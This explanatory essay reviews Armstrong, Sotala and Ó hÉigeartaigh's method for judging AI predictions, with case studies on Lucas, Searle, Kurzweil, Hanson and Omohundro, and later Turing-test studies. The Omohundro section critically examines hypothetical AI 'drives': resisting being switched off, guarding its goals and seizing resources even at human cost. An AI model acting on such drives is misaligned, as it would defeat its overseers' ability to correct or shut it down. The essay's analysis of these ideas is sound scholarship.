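# How Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh judge AI predictions by taking them apart

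## Sorting a prediction and finding what it claims

People were predicting the future of artificial intelligence (AI) before the field had a name. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by about 2000 a computer would fool human questioners 30% of the time in a short typed conversation. Later writers said that human-level AI, meaning a machine that matches people across cognitive tasks, was coming soon, decades away, or impossible. Few of them sounded unsure. Readers have little basis for deciding which of them to believe, because the forecasts concern a machine that nobody had built at the time, and the specialists contradict one another.

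Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, set out a way of judging AI predictions by taking them apart. Stuart Armstrong and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Kaj Sotala contributed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2014). Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had already introduced the same classification and applied it to predictions that give a date for AI. They called that paper the first in a project and left other kinds of prediction for later.

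The 2014 paper reuses much of the earlier text alongside five case studies: the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI research, John Searle's Chinese Room, Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and Steve Omohundro's paper on "AI drives". The authors speak of a "toolbox" but don't name the method as a whole. They hoped people would use it on other contentious subjects too.

### Types and methods

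Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh count any statement about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction, whether or not it gives a date. People who believe the statement must expect a different future from people who don't. The law of conservation of energy meets this requirement, because anyone who accepts it expects every perpetual-motion machine to fail.

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions into four types. Timelines and outcomes are the familiar kind, such as the claim that AIs will replace scientists within a decade. Scenarios are conditional claims, such as that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. A plan is a claim that a particular course of action will work, for instance that engineers will get an AI if they scan somebody's brain in enough detail and simulate it on a computer. The last type, issues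 and metastatements, covers problems facing a particular approach to AI, as well as claims about AI or the AI field as a whole. An example is the physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody will build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge.

They then ask how the predictor arrived at the claim, and list six methods.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Derives an outcome from the factors that produce it | A physicist works out the final state of a system from its energy, momentum and charge |
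| Non-causal model | Extends a past trend without explaining it | Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip |
| Outside view | Predicts a case from the record of others that seem similar | Chips, hard drives and networks have improved exponentially, so AI will too |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from logic or from concepts | No machine can recognise a certain truth about itself, so AI is impossible |
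| Expert judgement | Lets a specialist's feel for the field fill gaps in the reasoning | A computer scientist believes that a given amount of computing power will be enough for AI |
| Non-expert judgement | Rests on the opinion of an outsider, or of an expert in something else | A chief executive or a historian says when AI will arrive |

Most real predictions mix several of these, often in ways that can be hard to see. Suppose an expert announces that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, and uses Moore's law to find the year. The trend seems well supported, but it only predicts when computers will reach that power. The claim that this much power will produce an AI is the expert's own opinion, so the forecast is no more reliable than that opinion.

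The list isn't very tidy, because four of the entries are ways of reasoning and two describe who is talking. This was plainer in 2012, when Armstrong and Sotala called those two "expert authority" and "non-expert authority". Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh offer the scheme as an aid to clear analysis and invite others to change it.

### Lucas, Edmonds and the shrinking claim

The next step after classifying a prediction is to find the part of it that could turn out false. Sometimes this only takes careful reading. When the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber forecast an "Omega point" around 2040, a reader had to work out what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what wouldn't. Philosophical arguments need more work. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh's main example is one that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961.

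Lucas built on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. In any formal system rich enough to contain arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "there is no proof of G in this system". A proof of G in the system would make G false, so a consistent system never proves G, and G is therefore true. A person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true. Lucas held that a machine is a formal system and can't do this for its own G, so no machine will ever equal a human mind.

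Lucas's argument is awkward as a prediction because he put no limit on what intelligent machines could do, so it is hard to name any performance that would show him to be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues therefore turn to the intuition that seems to lie behind the argument, that sentences like G create real difficulties for anyone building an AI. They draw a more modest claim from it: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs." In the 2012 version, the programmers would have to deal with the problem "somehow".

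Lucas might well disown that claim, as Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge. They want the most reasonable testable version of an argument, and they warn against using this step to exaggerate an opponent's position or to narrow one's own so that it is easier to defend, tricks Schopenhauer catalogued in the nineteenth century. Their own version is still vague, because "a problem" could mean anything from an afternoon's debugging to a permanent barrier, and without a threshold almost any outcome would fit.

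Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh get further with Lucas's argument when they examine its premises rather than its conclusion. They look for hidden assumptions, unstated premises without which the prediction doesn't follow, including ones the predictor never consciously held. In classical logic a single contradiction proves anything, yet people function with contradictory beliefs. Neither people nor computers can instantly prove everything that follows from what they accept. Armstrong and Sotala add that no one has written down a human's Gödel sentence, so nobody knows whether people would pass the test Lucas sets for machines.

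Lucas's argument therefore needs the premise that a program running on a real computer is more like a logically omniscient formal system, which has already drawn every possible inference, than like a person. A defender of Lucas could fairly reply that the argument is about what a system can prove in principle, given unlimited time. But the defender would then have to explain why a limit in principle should stop engineers in practice.

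Extraction usually leaves a smaller claim than the original. The paper's clearest example is an argument by Bruce Edmonds, based on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show roughly that no problem-solving procedure beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. Edmonds concluded that there can be no universal intelligence, meaning one that outperforms all others in every circumstance. This does not rule out human-level AI, though it may seem to at first, because an algorithm could do better than every human in every situation humans will ever meet and still fall short in some circumstance that no one will encounter. Accepting Edmonds's proof therefore gives someone almost no reason to change their expectations about the future.

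The smaller claim is also safer. If a strong claim S implies a weaker claim W, then W is true in every future in which S is true, and perhaps in others, so W is at least as probable as S. Exposing a hidden assumption also makes a prediction safer, because the prediction then covers only those futures in which the assumption holds. But these changes make the prediction less informative. Taken far enough, as with Edmonds, the process ends in a statement that is nearly certain but useless for planning.

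### The Chinese Room

Searle's Chinese Room, a philosophical thought experiment published in 1980, is the hardest case for extraction because it seems to contain no prediction. Searle was attacking what he called "strong AI", the belief that a computer with the right program literally has mental states. He asked readers to imagine a program that could converse in Chinese as well as a human. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a closed room with the program's instructions on paper. When notes in Chinese come in, he follows the instructions symbol by symbol and passes out the resulting symbols. To people outside, the room appears to converse in Chinese, yet Searle understands none of it, and there is no one else in the room. A computer running the same program does nothing that he isn't doing, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

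Armstrong and colleagues find four assumptions in this:

- The room preserves whatever matters about the program.
- Intuitions about the room are therefore a guide to algorithms in general.
- The intuition that the room only shuffles symbols (syntax) and grasps no meaning (semantics) is correct.
- The intuition that human beings do grasp meaning is also correct.

Plenty of people reject at least one of them. In a comment under Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 3*, an online version of the case, one reader compared the man in the room to the laws of physics, which carry out the workings of a Chinese speaker's brain. Nobody thinks the laws of physics must understand Chinese before the speaker can. On that view, Searle's ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant to whether the whole system understands it. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh say Searle's expertise can't settle the matter, since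 philosophers such as Daniel Dennett also disagree with him.

The larger obstacle for a forecaster is that Searle conceded every point about behaviour. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he wrote that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but "I still understand nothing". Even a perfect artificial conversationalist would not refute his argument.

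So Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh set the thought experiment aside and search the remarks around it. Searle's paper also criticizes the AI research of his day, which a pure thought experiment doesn't need to do. He took a real program as his example, a story-understanding system by Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, and he scoffed at the computer scientist John McCarthy's suggestion that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. His targets belonged to symbolic AI, the early approach that programmed intelligence as explicit rules over symbols. Armstrong and his colleagues call it GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI", and illustrate it with SHRDLU, a program from around 1970. SHRDLU's vocabulary included "red", "block" and "pick up", and it could respond sensibly to an order to pick up a big red block. On Searle's view, the English labels made it easy to credit the program with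 concepts it didn't have.

From this material they extract three predictions:

1. Philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics may help people design better AIs.
2. The proponents of symbolic AI mistake symbol manipulation for understanding, and their approach will not succeed.
3. Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions.

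Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh judge the claims about philosophy and about symbolic AI correct, citing "the move away from GOFAI" as proof, and say it is too early to judge the one about brain-like components.

That proof has nothing to do with philosophy. Researchers gave up on symbolic AI as their main approach, but this doesn't show that anyone made philosophical progress on meaning, or that such progress helped a single designer. Confirming the prediction would take a case where it did help, and nothing could refute the prediction, since the claim is only that philosophy "may help". Armstrong later argued, in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, that algorithms do have to solve part of the problem. He imagined a detailed encyclopaedia in an undeciphered script, which is useless until the reader also has a short bilingual text that ties some of its words to a known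 language. The example supports the idea that the gap between symbols and meanings is a practical matter, but it doesn't show whether philosophers are the people who close it.

The decline of symbolic AI is much better evidence for the prediction that symbolic AI would fail. Even so, Searle may have been right about the outcome but wrong about the cause, or he may not have addressed it. Another commenter on Armstrong's post blamed complexity, because programmers could not write out common knowledge as explicit formal models and the number of inferences to check exploded. Searle never mentioned complexity. His argument also applies to every computer program, including those that replaced the symbolic ones, so the success of the replacements hardly supports it. And Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh framed this prediction some thirty years after Searle wrote, when they already knew that symbolic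 AI had declined. Armstrong answered that he hadn't called these good predictions, "just that they were there", and that Searle had made a cogent point about misleading labels. The paper is more convincing on the page where they write that the decline "cannot be claimed as vindication of Searle's approach" than on the next, where they treat the same decline as proof.

### Brain-like machines and the Turing test

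The prediction about brain-like components began as a story about two teams racing to build an AI that passes the Turing test, in which a questioner types to a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to pick out the human. One team uses standard programming, and the other builds with brain tissue or something like it. If Searle is right, only the second team's machine might really understand anything. But this gives no reason to expect the second team to win, because Searle allowed that a machine without understanding could behave perfectly. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh have to add the premise that faking understanding is harder than having it. They call this premise reasonable, and perhaps it is, but the whole prediction depends on it. If the programmers win, the natural conclusion is that the premise was wrong, and the result would not contradict what Searle argued in 1980.

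In 2014 no machine had convincingly passed the Turing test, but some large language models, systems that learn to produce language from enormous quantities of text, now have. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants hold five-minute conversations with a person and a machine side by side. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Guessing would give 50%. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, reached 56%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, reached only 23%, so the interrogators were not merely guessing. In a later round with fifteen-minute conversations, they picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%.

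This is a stricter standard than Turing's own forecast. According to *Who are you?* (2026), the five-minute, 70% figure that people often treat as the pass mark comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. Turing expected questioners to be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Those who questioned GPT-4.5 were right 27% of the time.

The coaching mattered a great deal. With only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator and some background information, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A newer experiment weakens that objection. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same instructions as the human players and let it write its own role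 description. The games were in Finnish and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had publicly predicted that the model would fail. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With only 36 games, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the model from a human, but it gives no sign of a large one.

A machine can pass even when its words differ detectably from a person's. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected written answers to questions about short stories from people and GPT models, and asked judges which was which. A simple statistical classifier, using features such as punctuation, typing errors and length, separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92% accuracy. GPT-5 was also good at telling them apart. Human judges did better than chance but considerably worse than GPT-5, and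 they had found the older GPT-4 easier to catch. So machines pass partly because judges don't use the clues available to them. Speech was harder to fake than text, at least early in the year. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time.

In typed conversation, then, one of the two teams has finished the race. Which team depends on whether a neural network running on ordinary computers counts as brain-like.

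There is a decent case that the prediction comes out right. Jones and Bergen describe large language models as "connectionist systems", meaning networks of many simple connected units, an idea that researchers took loosely from neurons. Nobody writes a model's rules of conversation by hand; it learns them in training, which adjusts the strengths of its connections. Such a model looks brain-like compared with SHRDLU, or with anything that "standard programming techniques" would have suggested to Searle in 1980.

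The case against is closer to Searle's argument. A language model is still a program, and a patient enough man in a room could do its arithmetic on paper without learning Chinese. The earlier wording supports this reading, since Armstrong and Sotala set "advanced algorithms" against "modified human brains", and a language model is clearly an advanced algorithm. That version also required the winner to seem conscious, which is more than passing for human in a chat. On this reading, the programmers succeeded first and the prediction looks wrong.

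The second reading is better, because the prediction was supposed to come from Searle's intuitions, and he objected to formal programs of every kind. Even that reading doesn't quite refute the prediction, which applies only if everything else is equal. No team working with brain tissue has had anything like the money, data and effort that went into language models, so the two approaches have never competed on the equal terms the prediction assumes.

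## Testing the model behind a prediction: Kurzweil and Omohundro

Unlike Searle, someone who extends a trend often gives critics no premise to examine except that the trend has held so far. Critics can vary the numbers inside such a model to see how sensitive it is, but this doesn't show whether the pattern was more than a coincidence. To test that, Armstrong and colleagues imagine that history had gone somewhat differently and ask whether the model would still have worked. They call this a "counterfactual resiliency check". Armstrong had proposed it in a 2012 blog post, *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*.

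### Rewriting history

Suppose a model uses past trends T to make a prediction P, and the real outcome is O. The tester looks for a plausible history in which T, and therefore P, is different but O is the same, or one in which T and P are the same but O is different. In either history, the model's prediction is wrong. If such histories are easy to find, the model is doubtful, or it depends on something its author left out.

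Armstrong's introductory example is a man who believes that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther's 95 theses of 1517, whatever happened elsewhere. An asteroid landing in the English Channel would not change the date of the theses, but it would prevent Western dominance. A Luther-like monk could also have appeared in 1217, and the Church could have burnt him and carried on as before. The model would then have predicted Western dominance in 1617, three centuries too early. The believer will object that "barring asteroids" went without saying, and that Luther needed printing presses and people who could read. Armstrong welcomes that reply because the believer has started to name the conditions the model needs.

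His first serious target was a model by economist Robin Hanson. Hanson treats human brain growth, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions that each sped up growth. He uses the gaps between them and the growth rates that followed to project another revolution about three centuries after the industrial one, with the economy then doubling every week or two. He thinks only AI or brain emulations, meaning working computer copies of human brains, could cause this.

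T is easy to change. A different climate could have kept people hunting for much longer. Farming could have started earlier if people had had better crops and hundreds of domesticable species instead of 30 or 40. The ancient Greeks had steam engines and mathematicians, so perhaps they could have industrialised. O can also change while the dates of farming and industry stay the same. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might be easy to preserve and slice, and engineers might have built emulations in the 1960s. Armstrong concluded that Hanson's model fails.

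Readers of the post were less sure. One pointed out that a Greek industrial revolution would only shorten the gap after farming from about 12,000 years to about 10,000, which might shift Hanson's date for emulations by a decade. Armstrong answered that different growth rates and starting times are enough to break the model. They probably aren't enough to break a forecast this loose, though the decade was only the reader's guess. The hibernating ancestors are a bigger problem for Hanson, since they change the outcome without changing his data. But Armstrong conceded that life might never have been able to develop that way.

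Another reader asked how anyone judges whether an imagined history is plausible. If the only basis is someone's say-so, the whole argument has no better support. In the Greek example, according to one commenter, early steam engines couldn't compete with animals walking in a circle until coal mining made fuel cheap, and ironworkers couldn't yet make safe boilers. If that is right, the industrial revolution was much harder to move in time than Armstrong supposed. Someone else claimed that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a very long time without it. Armstrong accepted that this would count in Hanson's favour, since it suggests a common cause that his imagined histories ignore. Others attributed it to the end of the last ice age, and the thread didn't settle the question.

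So the verdict on Hanson depends on questions in archaeology and the history of metalworking. Armstrong regards this as progress. The defender of a model now has to give it up, show that the imagined history is inconsistent with the model, or explain why the imagined change would make no difference, and people can look for evidence on each of these. He also admitted that the check "feels very informal and subjective for the moment". It is a good way to find out what two people disagree about, but it doesn't reliably show whether a model should pass or fail.

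### Kurzweil's law and Moore's

Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and entrepreneur who has built systems for recognising text and speech. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he proposed a Law of Accelerating Returns, which says that the evolution of life, the development of technology and the growth of computing are all parts of one acceleration. His broader Law of Time and Chaos also covers the history of the universe and the growth of an organism. Armstrong classified Kurzweil's model as non-causal in 2012. By 2014 he and his co-authors called it causal, because Kurzweil tries to explain the acceleration rather than just extrapolate from it.

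Kurzweil's law does badly in the check under either label. A meteor or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have brought down the European states before the Renaissance. Anyone who thinks the law fixes the pace of evolution and history has to reject much accepted science about planets, evolution and societies. Kurzweil isn't an expert in those subjects, and Armstrong and colleagues, who call the law "a literary device", could find no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who had endorsed it.

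They think much better of it as simply a trend in computing, where it amounts to Moore's law and similar patterns. In 2012, Armstrong tried to imagine events that would have stopped Moore's law. He supposed that silicon was scarce, that Intel went bust early, and that nobody discovered photolithography, the technique that prints circuits onto silicon with light. None of these would clearly have stopped the doubling. The strongest candidate he found was a worldwide communist takeover, since there is some evidence that communist states had no Moore's law of their own. This revealed a hidden assumption that the law needs a market economy.

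One commenter suspected that Armstrong had been gentler with Moore's law, since he had used natural disasters against Kurzweil's law but had not imagined an asteroid hitting the computer industry in 1985. Armstrong fairly replied that Kurzweil's law already covers a history full of disasters, so a few more shouldn't hurt it if it is true, whereas Moore's law covers a few decades of one industry. A harder objection to answer is that Moore's law had repeated itself some 25 times, against four revolutions for Hanson, and any pattern with 25 repetitions will look sturdy. Armstrong said that Hanson and Kurzweil both include Moore's law in their data and so have at least as many data points. But as another reader noted, Hanson's pattern is about whole eras of growth, so including data on computer chips doesn't give him more eras.

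Moore's law also passes the test for an odd reason. Armstrong and colleagues write that the law is so hard to break, even in imagination, partly because there is no agreement on why it works. By that standard, the less anyone understands a trend, the better it will do on the test. They also say that the law survived moves to new technologies, "from transistors to GPUs", but GPUs (graphics processors) are made of transistors.

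Moore's law has weakened since then. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* shows that transistor counts stayed close to a doubling every two years from 1971 to 2021. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, presents data on ordinary processors up to 2025 and says that the law is "definitely slowing". Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM's newest prototype packs in transistors nearly twice as densely as the company's 2021 chip, whereas doubling every two years would have given more than five times the density.

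Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds that the cost per transistor was roughly flat for years and is now rising in the newest generations of chips. Not all the trends related to Moore's law have continued, either. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the price of a byte of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, has been flat for over a decade, so it had stopped falling at about the time Armstrong and colleagues were vouching for such trends.

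Computing power in the wider sense is still getting cheaper quickly, at least for AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate uses the chips' theoretical peak performance, and the growth was uneven. Someone relying on Moore's law in 2014 would have been right to predict cheap computing for AI, but their predictions of the number of transistors on a chip would have started to go wrong.

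The check couldn't have given any warning of this, because a trend that doesn't depend on accidents of history can still run out. One commenter did raise the danger, writing that progress must slow near physical limits because a working component can only be so small. Another answered that engineers had often broken supposed limits, such as the top speed of a telephone line. Imagining a different past doesn't help to decide which of them is right.

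### Scoring the forecasts

Kurzweil's book also contains a long list of predictions for 2009, which give him a track record to check, and that is better evidence than his reputation. Armstrong and colleagues broke the list into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer rated as many statements as they liked, in random order, with a minimum of ten, and one rated all 172. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

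Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. This time there were 105 statements and 34 assessors, who made 3,078 assessments.

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 (531 assessments) | Predictions for 2019 (3,078 assessments) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 (27%) | about 12% |
| Weakly true | 82 (15%) | about 12% |
| Could not decide | 58 (11%) | about 10% |
| Weakly false | 73 (14%) | about 15% |
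| False | 172 (32%) | about 50% |

A separate group of volunteers was harsher about the 2009 predictions. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post on the results, they judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. They didn't go through the predictions in random order, so their figures deserve less weight.

Kurzweil's own counts are far higher. He claimed 102 correct out of 108 on one occasion and 127 out of 147 on another. The science writer John Rennie examined the 102 in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil called 89 of them "entirely correct" and the other 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He also interpreted the wording of his predictions generously. He had predicted eyeglasses that project images into the wearer's eyes, and he defended this by arguing that some existed and that he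 had never said they would be common.

Part of the gap may come from how people count. If four statements all depend on one technology that never arrived, a volunteer marks four failures where Kurzweil might count one. But his totals are close to the volunteers' 172, and only very lopsided counting would turn 43% into 94%.

Armstrong and colleagues call the volunteers' score "impressive" because many of the predictions were quite specific. It is hard to know whether they are right, because nobody measured how difficult each prediction was, and the assessors in 2020 were told to ignore difficulty. The prediction they rated highest for 2019 was that there would still be a human underclass. Armstrong defends it because many people in 1999 expected a utopia, but it was a much easier prediction than a new kind of computer. In the 2009 list, Kurzweil forecast that intelligent roads would be in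 use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true, so a failed forecast scored 50%.

Even a strikingly successful prediction may have taken little foresight. Admirers say that in 1990 Kurzweil foresaw the online society, but Rennie replies that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

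Armstrong wrote that Kurzweil had done much better than chance, but when a reader asked what the chance rate was, he replied that it was a subjective impression. It would be fairer to compare Kurzweil's predictions with what other people expected in 1999. One commenter had read Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out and thought there might be a copy at home with "agree" or "disagree" marked beside each prediction, which would be more useful than another panel of volunteers.

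Armstrong and colleagues conclude from Kurzweil's decent predictions and bad self-assessment that people should give more attention to his model than to his judgement, which they say is a common finding about experts. The self-assessment does support doubting his judgement. Kurzweil scored himself at 94% when independent readers gave him 43%, so he isn't learning much from his mistakes. The scores are weaker evidence about the model, because the predictions combine a computing trend with Kurzweil's ideas about how people would use the computers.

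Transistor counts stayed close to Moore's law through 2019, but Kurzweil's predictions for that year were less accurate than his earlier ones. All 34 assessors agreed on only five statements, all of which they judged false. These were mostly about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The trend held up even though Kurzweil's picture of daily life did not, which fits the advice of Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh. But that advice gives a forecaster very little help, because a trend in computing power can't be used to predict whether people will want to wear virtual reality goggles.

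Kurzweil's book is partly a story in which he talks with Molly, a woman living through the coming century. Armstrong and colleagues extract two predictions from it. They consider it quite safe to predict that people will attribute feelings to AIs, since people have done so with trees and storms. They are much less confident that friendly relations between humans and machines will hold a mixed society together, because an AI's mind might be so alien that social pressure would not affect it.

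### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that such a machine could be dangerous even if nobody programmed it to be hostile. One of his examples is a superintelligent chess computer programmed only to play well. It has a reason to improve itself, because a better version would win more games, and to protect itself, because it can't win if someone switches it off. It also has reasons to guard its goal against changes and to acquire more resources. These tendencies, which Omohundro calls "drives", follow from almost any goal the machine might have, even though nobody programmed them in.

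Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's thesis into two claims. The weak claim, which they regard as nearly certain, is that an AI of a generic design could end up with these drives. Each step helps the chess computer win, so the whole sequence is consistent with its programming. The strong claim, that such AIs very likely would have the drives, needs several further assumptions.

The counterfactual check doesn't work on a philosophical argument, so Armstrong and colleagues use people as test cases. Armstrong and others have argued that an AI could have any motivation a human has. If so, and if the drives Omohundro describes are as general as he thinks, humans should have them too. Some do, and Omohundro cites the human desire for self-improvement as evidence. But plenty of people turn down powerful careers, and few work at becoming more rational. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning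 makes people fitter to serve Satan. A supporter of the strong claim therefore has to assume that superintelligent AIs would want different things from many humans, or that those humans would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues find this plausible but see no evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

But people can't rewrite their own brains or run a thousand copies of themselves, which weakens the comparison. They may seldom pursue power single-mindedly only because doing so is rarely worthwhile at human levels of ability.

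Omohundro also expects an AI to restate its goals as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and then to choose the action with the highest expected utility. He relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Armstrong and colleagues take to mean that others can exploit any agent that doesn't behave this way. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If it has a banana, it will pay a penny to swap it for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana, so it loses three pennies and ends up with what it had at the start.

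An agent that notices this has some reason to reform, but Armstrong and colleagues doubt that the reason is always strong enough. No real machine has enough computing power to work out the expected utility of every action, so the agent could get only part of the benefit. People are inconsistent and do buy useless extended warranties, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same trick. Agents might also agree to stay a little irrational to get along.

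Their most interesting objection is that reform is risky for the agent itself. A maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might omit one when it writes the function and then lose it permanently, so a cautious agent could reasonably decline to reform. The strong claim therefore also assumes that the advantages of being harder to exploit outweigh this risk, which is most likely where rivals are ready to exploit every mistake.

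Even then, we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises utility, because any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function if the function can be complicated enough. A machine that sits still all day maximises a function that rewards sitting still. To predict that AIs will seize resources even if people die as a result, Omohundro also needs realistic AIs to be similar enough for one description to fit nearly all of them, and their drives to be strong enough to override everything else. Armstrong and colleagues think both would follow if AIs had fairly simple goals. They consider that likely because human morality is so hard to write down as code, but they still count it as an assumption.

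They also see some support in the critics' failures. Roman Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marvin Minsky had argued for a similar thesis, that AIs will behave dangerously unless their programmers are exceptionally careful. People kept proposing easy ways around the danger, sometimes from the audience at conferences, and each time the thesis's defenders found the flaw. This is a reason to distrust the next easy fix, but it is much weaker evidence for the strong claim, because a danger can be hard to rule out and still be uncommon.

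Armstrong and colleagues suggest also using Omohundro's argument as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves. No real shopper behaves exactly as the curves predict, but an economist can start from them and ask how a particular market differs. An AI's designer could likewise explain where and why the AI would differ from Omohundro's chess computer, and whether that makes it safer. For a large language model, the explanation would have to begin with its goal, since nobody writes a utility function into one.

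## Judging the person who predicts: Dartmouth and Dreyfus

Omohundro's strong claim depends on assumptions that nobody can test yet, such as that most advanced AIs will have fairly simple goals. Anyone who accepts them relies on somebody's judgement, whether Omohundro's or their own. The same is true of most predictions about AI. Taking the argument apart helps because, as Armstrong and Sotala point out, it narrows the dispute enough to show whether the expert has relevant expertise. But the reader usually still has to take something on trust, so the last step is to decide how far to trust the person who supplied it.

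### When experts do well

Armstrong and colleagues start from the work of James Shanteau, a psychologist who studied experts in many professions and found that their performance depends mainly on the task. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and learns the next day whether it was right, while someone who forecasts human-level AI is predicting a single event that may be decades away. The table gives the properties from Shanteau's list that matter most here.

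| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Forecasting human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| They get feedback | They get none | Feedback may take decades |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | It happens once |
| They can break the problem into parts | They can't | Depends on the forecaster |
| They can analyse it objectively | They have only subjective impressions | Mostly subjective |
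| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | People expect errors |

Expert performance depends especially on feedback and falls sharply without it. Forecasters can do little about a lack of feedback except break the problem into parts. Someone who separately predicts the cost of computing, the amount an AI will need and the progress of software can find out which part was wrong much sooner than someone who just says "2040" and has to wait until then to learn anything.

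Later forecasting results fit Shanteau's account. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) did equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasts about AI can be good when the answer arrives within a year. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research.

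Armstrong and colleagues also recommend asking experts to design a model and then using the model to predict, citing research in which simple models often beat expert judgement. This works partly because a model gives the same fact the same weight every time, while a person's weighting varies with mood and recent events. However, much of the evidence comes from fields such as medicine, where thousands of past cases show which facts matter. There are no past cases of human-level AI, so the designer of a model of AI progress has to guess what belongs in it, though the model can still make the designer's judgement consistent and easier to inspect.

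When experts disagree, Armstrong and colleagues say readers should not rely on their own sense of who is right, since there is no evidence that people are good at choosing between competing experts. They suggest looking for a good track record, clear predictions that could prove wrong, contact with evidence and no rigid attachment to a theory. Except for the track record, these are mostly subjective impressions of someone else's subjective judgement, and they admit that when experts strongly disagree, it will usually be impossible to tell who is right.

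Armstrong and colleagues are stricter with outsiders, who can have good ideas but get no benefit of the doubt when a premise is weak. The danger is the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone impressive in one way is impressive in others. Ideally, readers wouldn't know who wrote an outsider's prediction. If they do know, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, to see whether the name makes the prediction seem better or worse, which would mean the reader is judging the author.

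### Grind and insight

How far to trust an expert also depends on what kind of progress the goal requires. Armstrong and colleagues use "grind" for progress that hard work and resources reliably produce, and "insight" for progress that needs new and unexpected ideas. People can often predict grind. Project managers are quite good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't working on it themselves, and Moore's law averages the efforts of many engineers. Forecasts based on Moore's law usually assume that AI needs only grind, whereas Deutsch thinks it needs new insights. A forecaster shouldn't assume grind just because it gives a neater date, and Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal to scan and simulate a brain is one of the few to make a convincing case that grind is enough.

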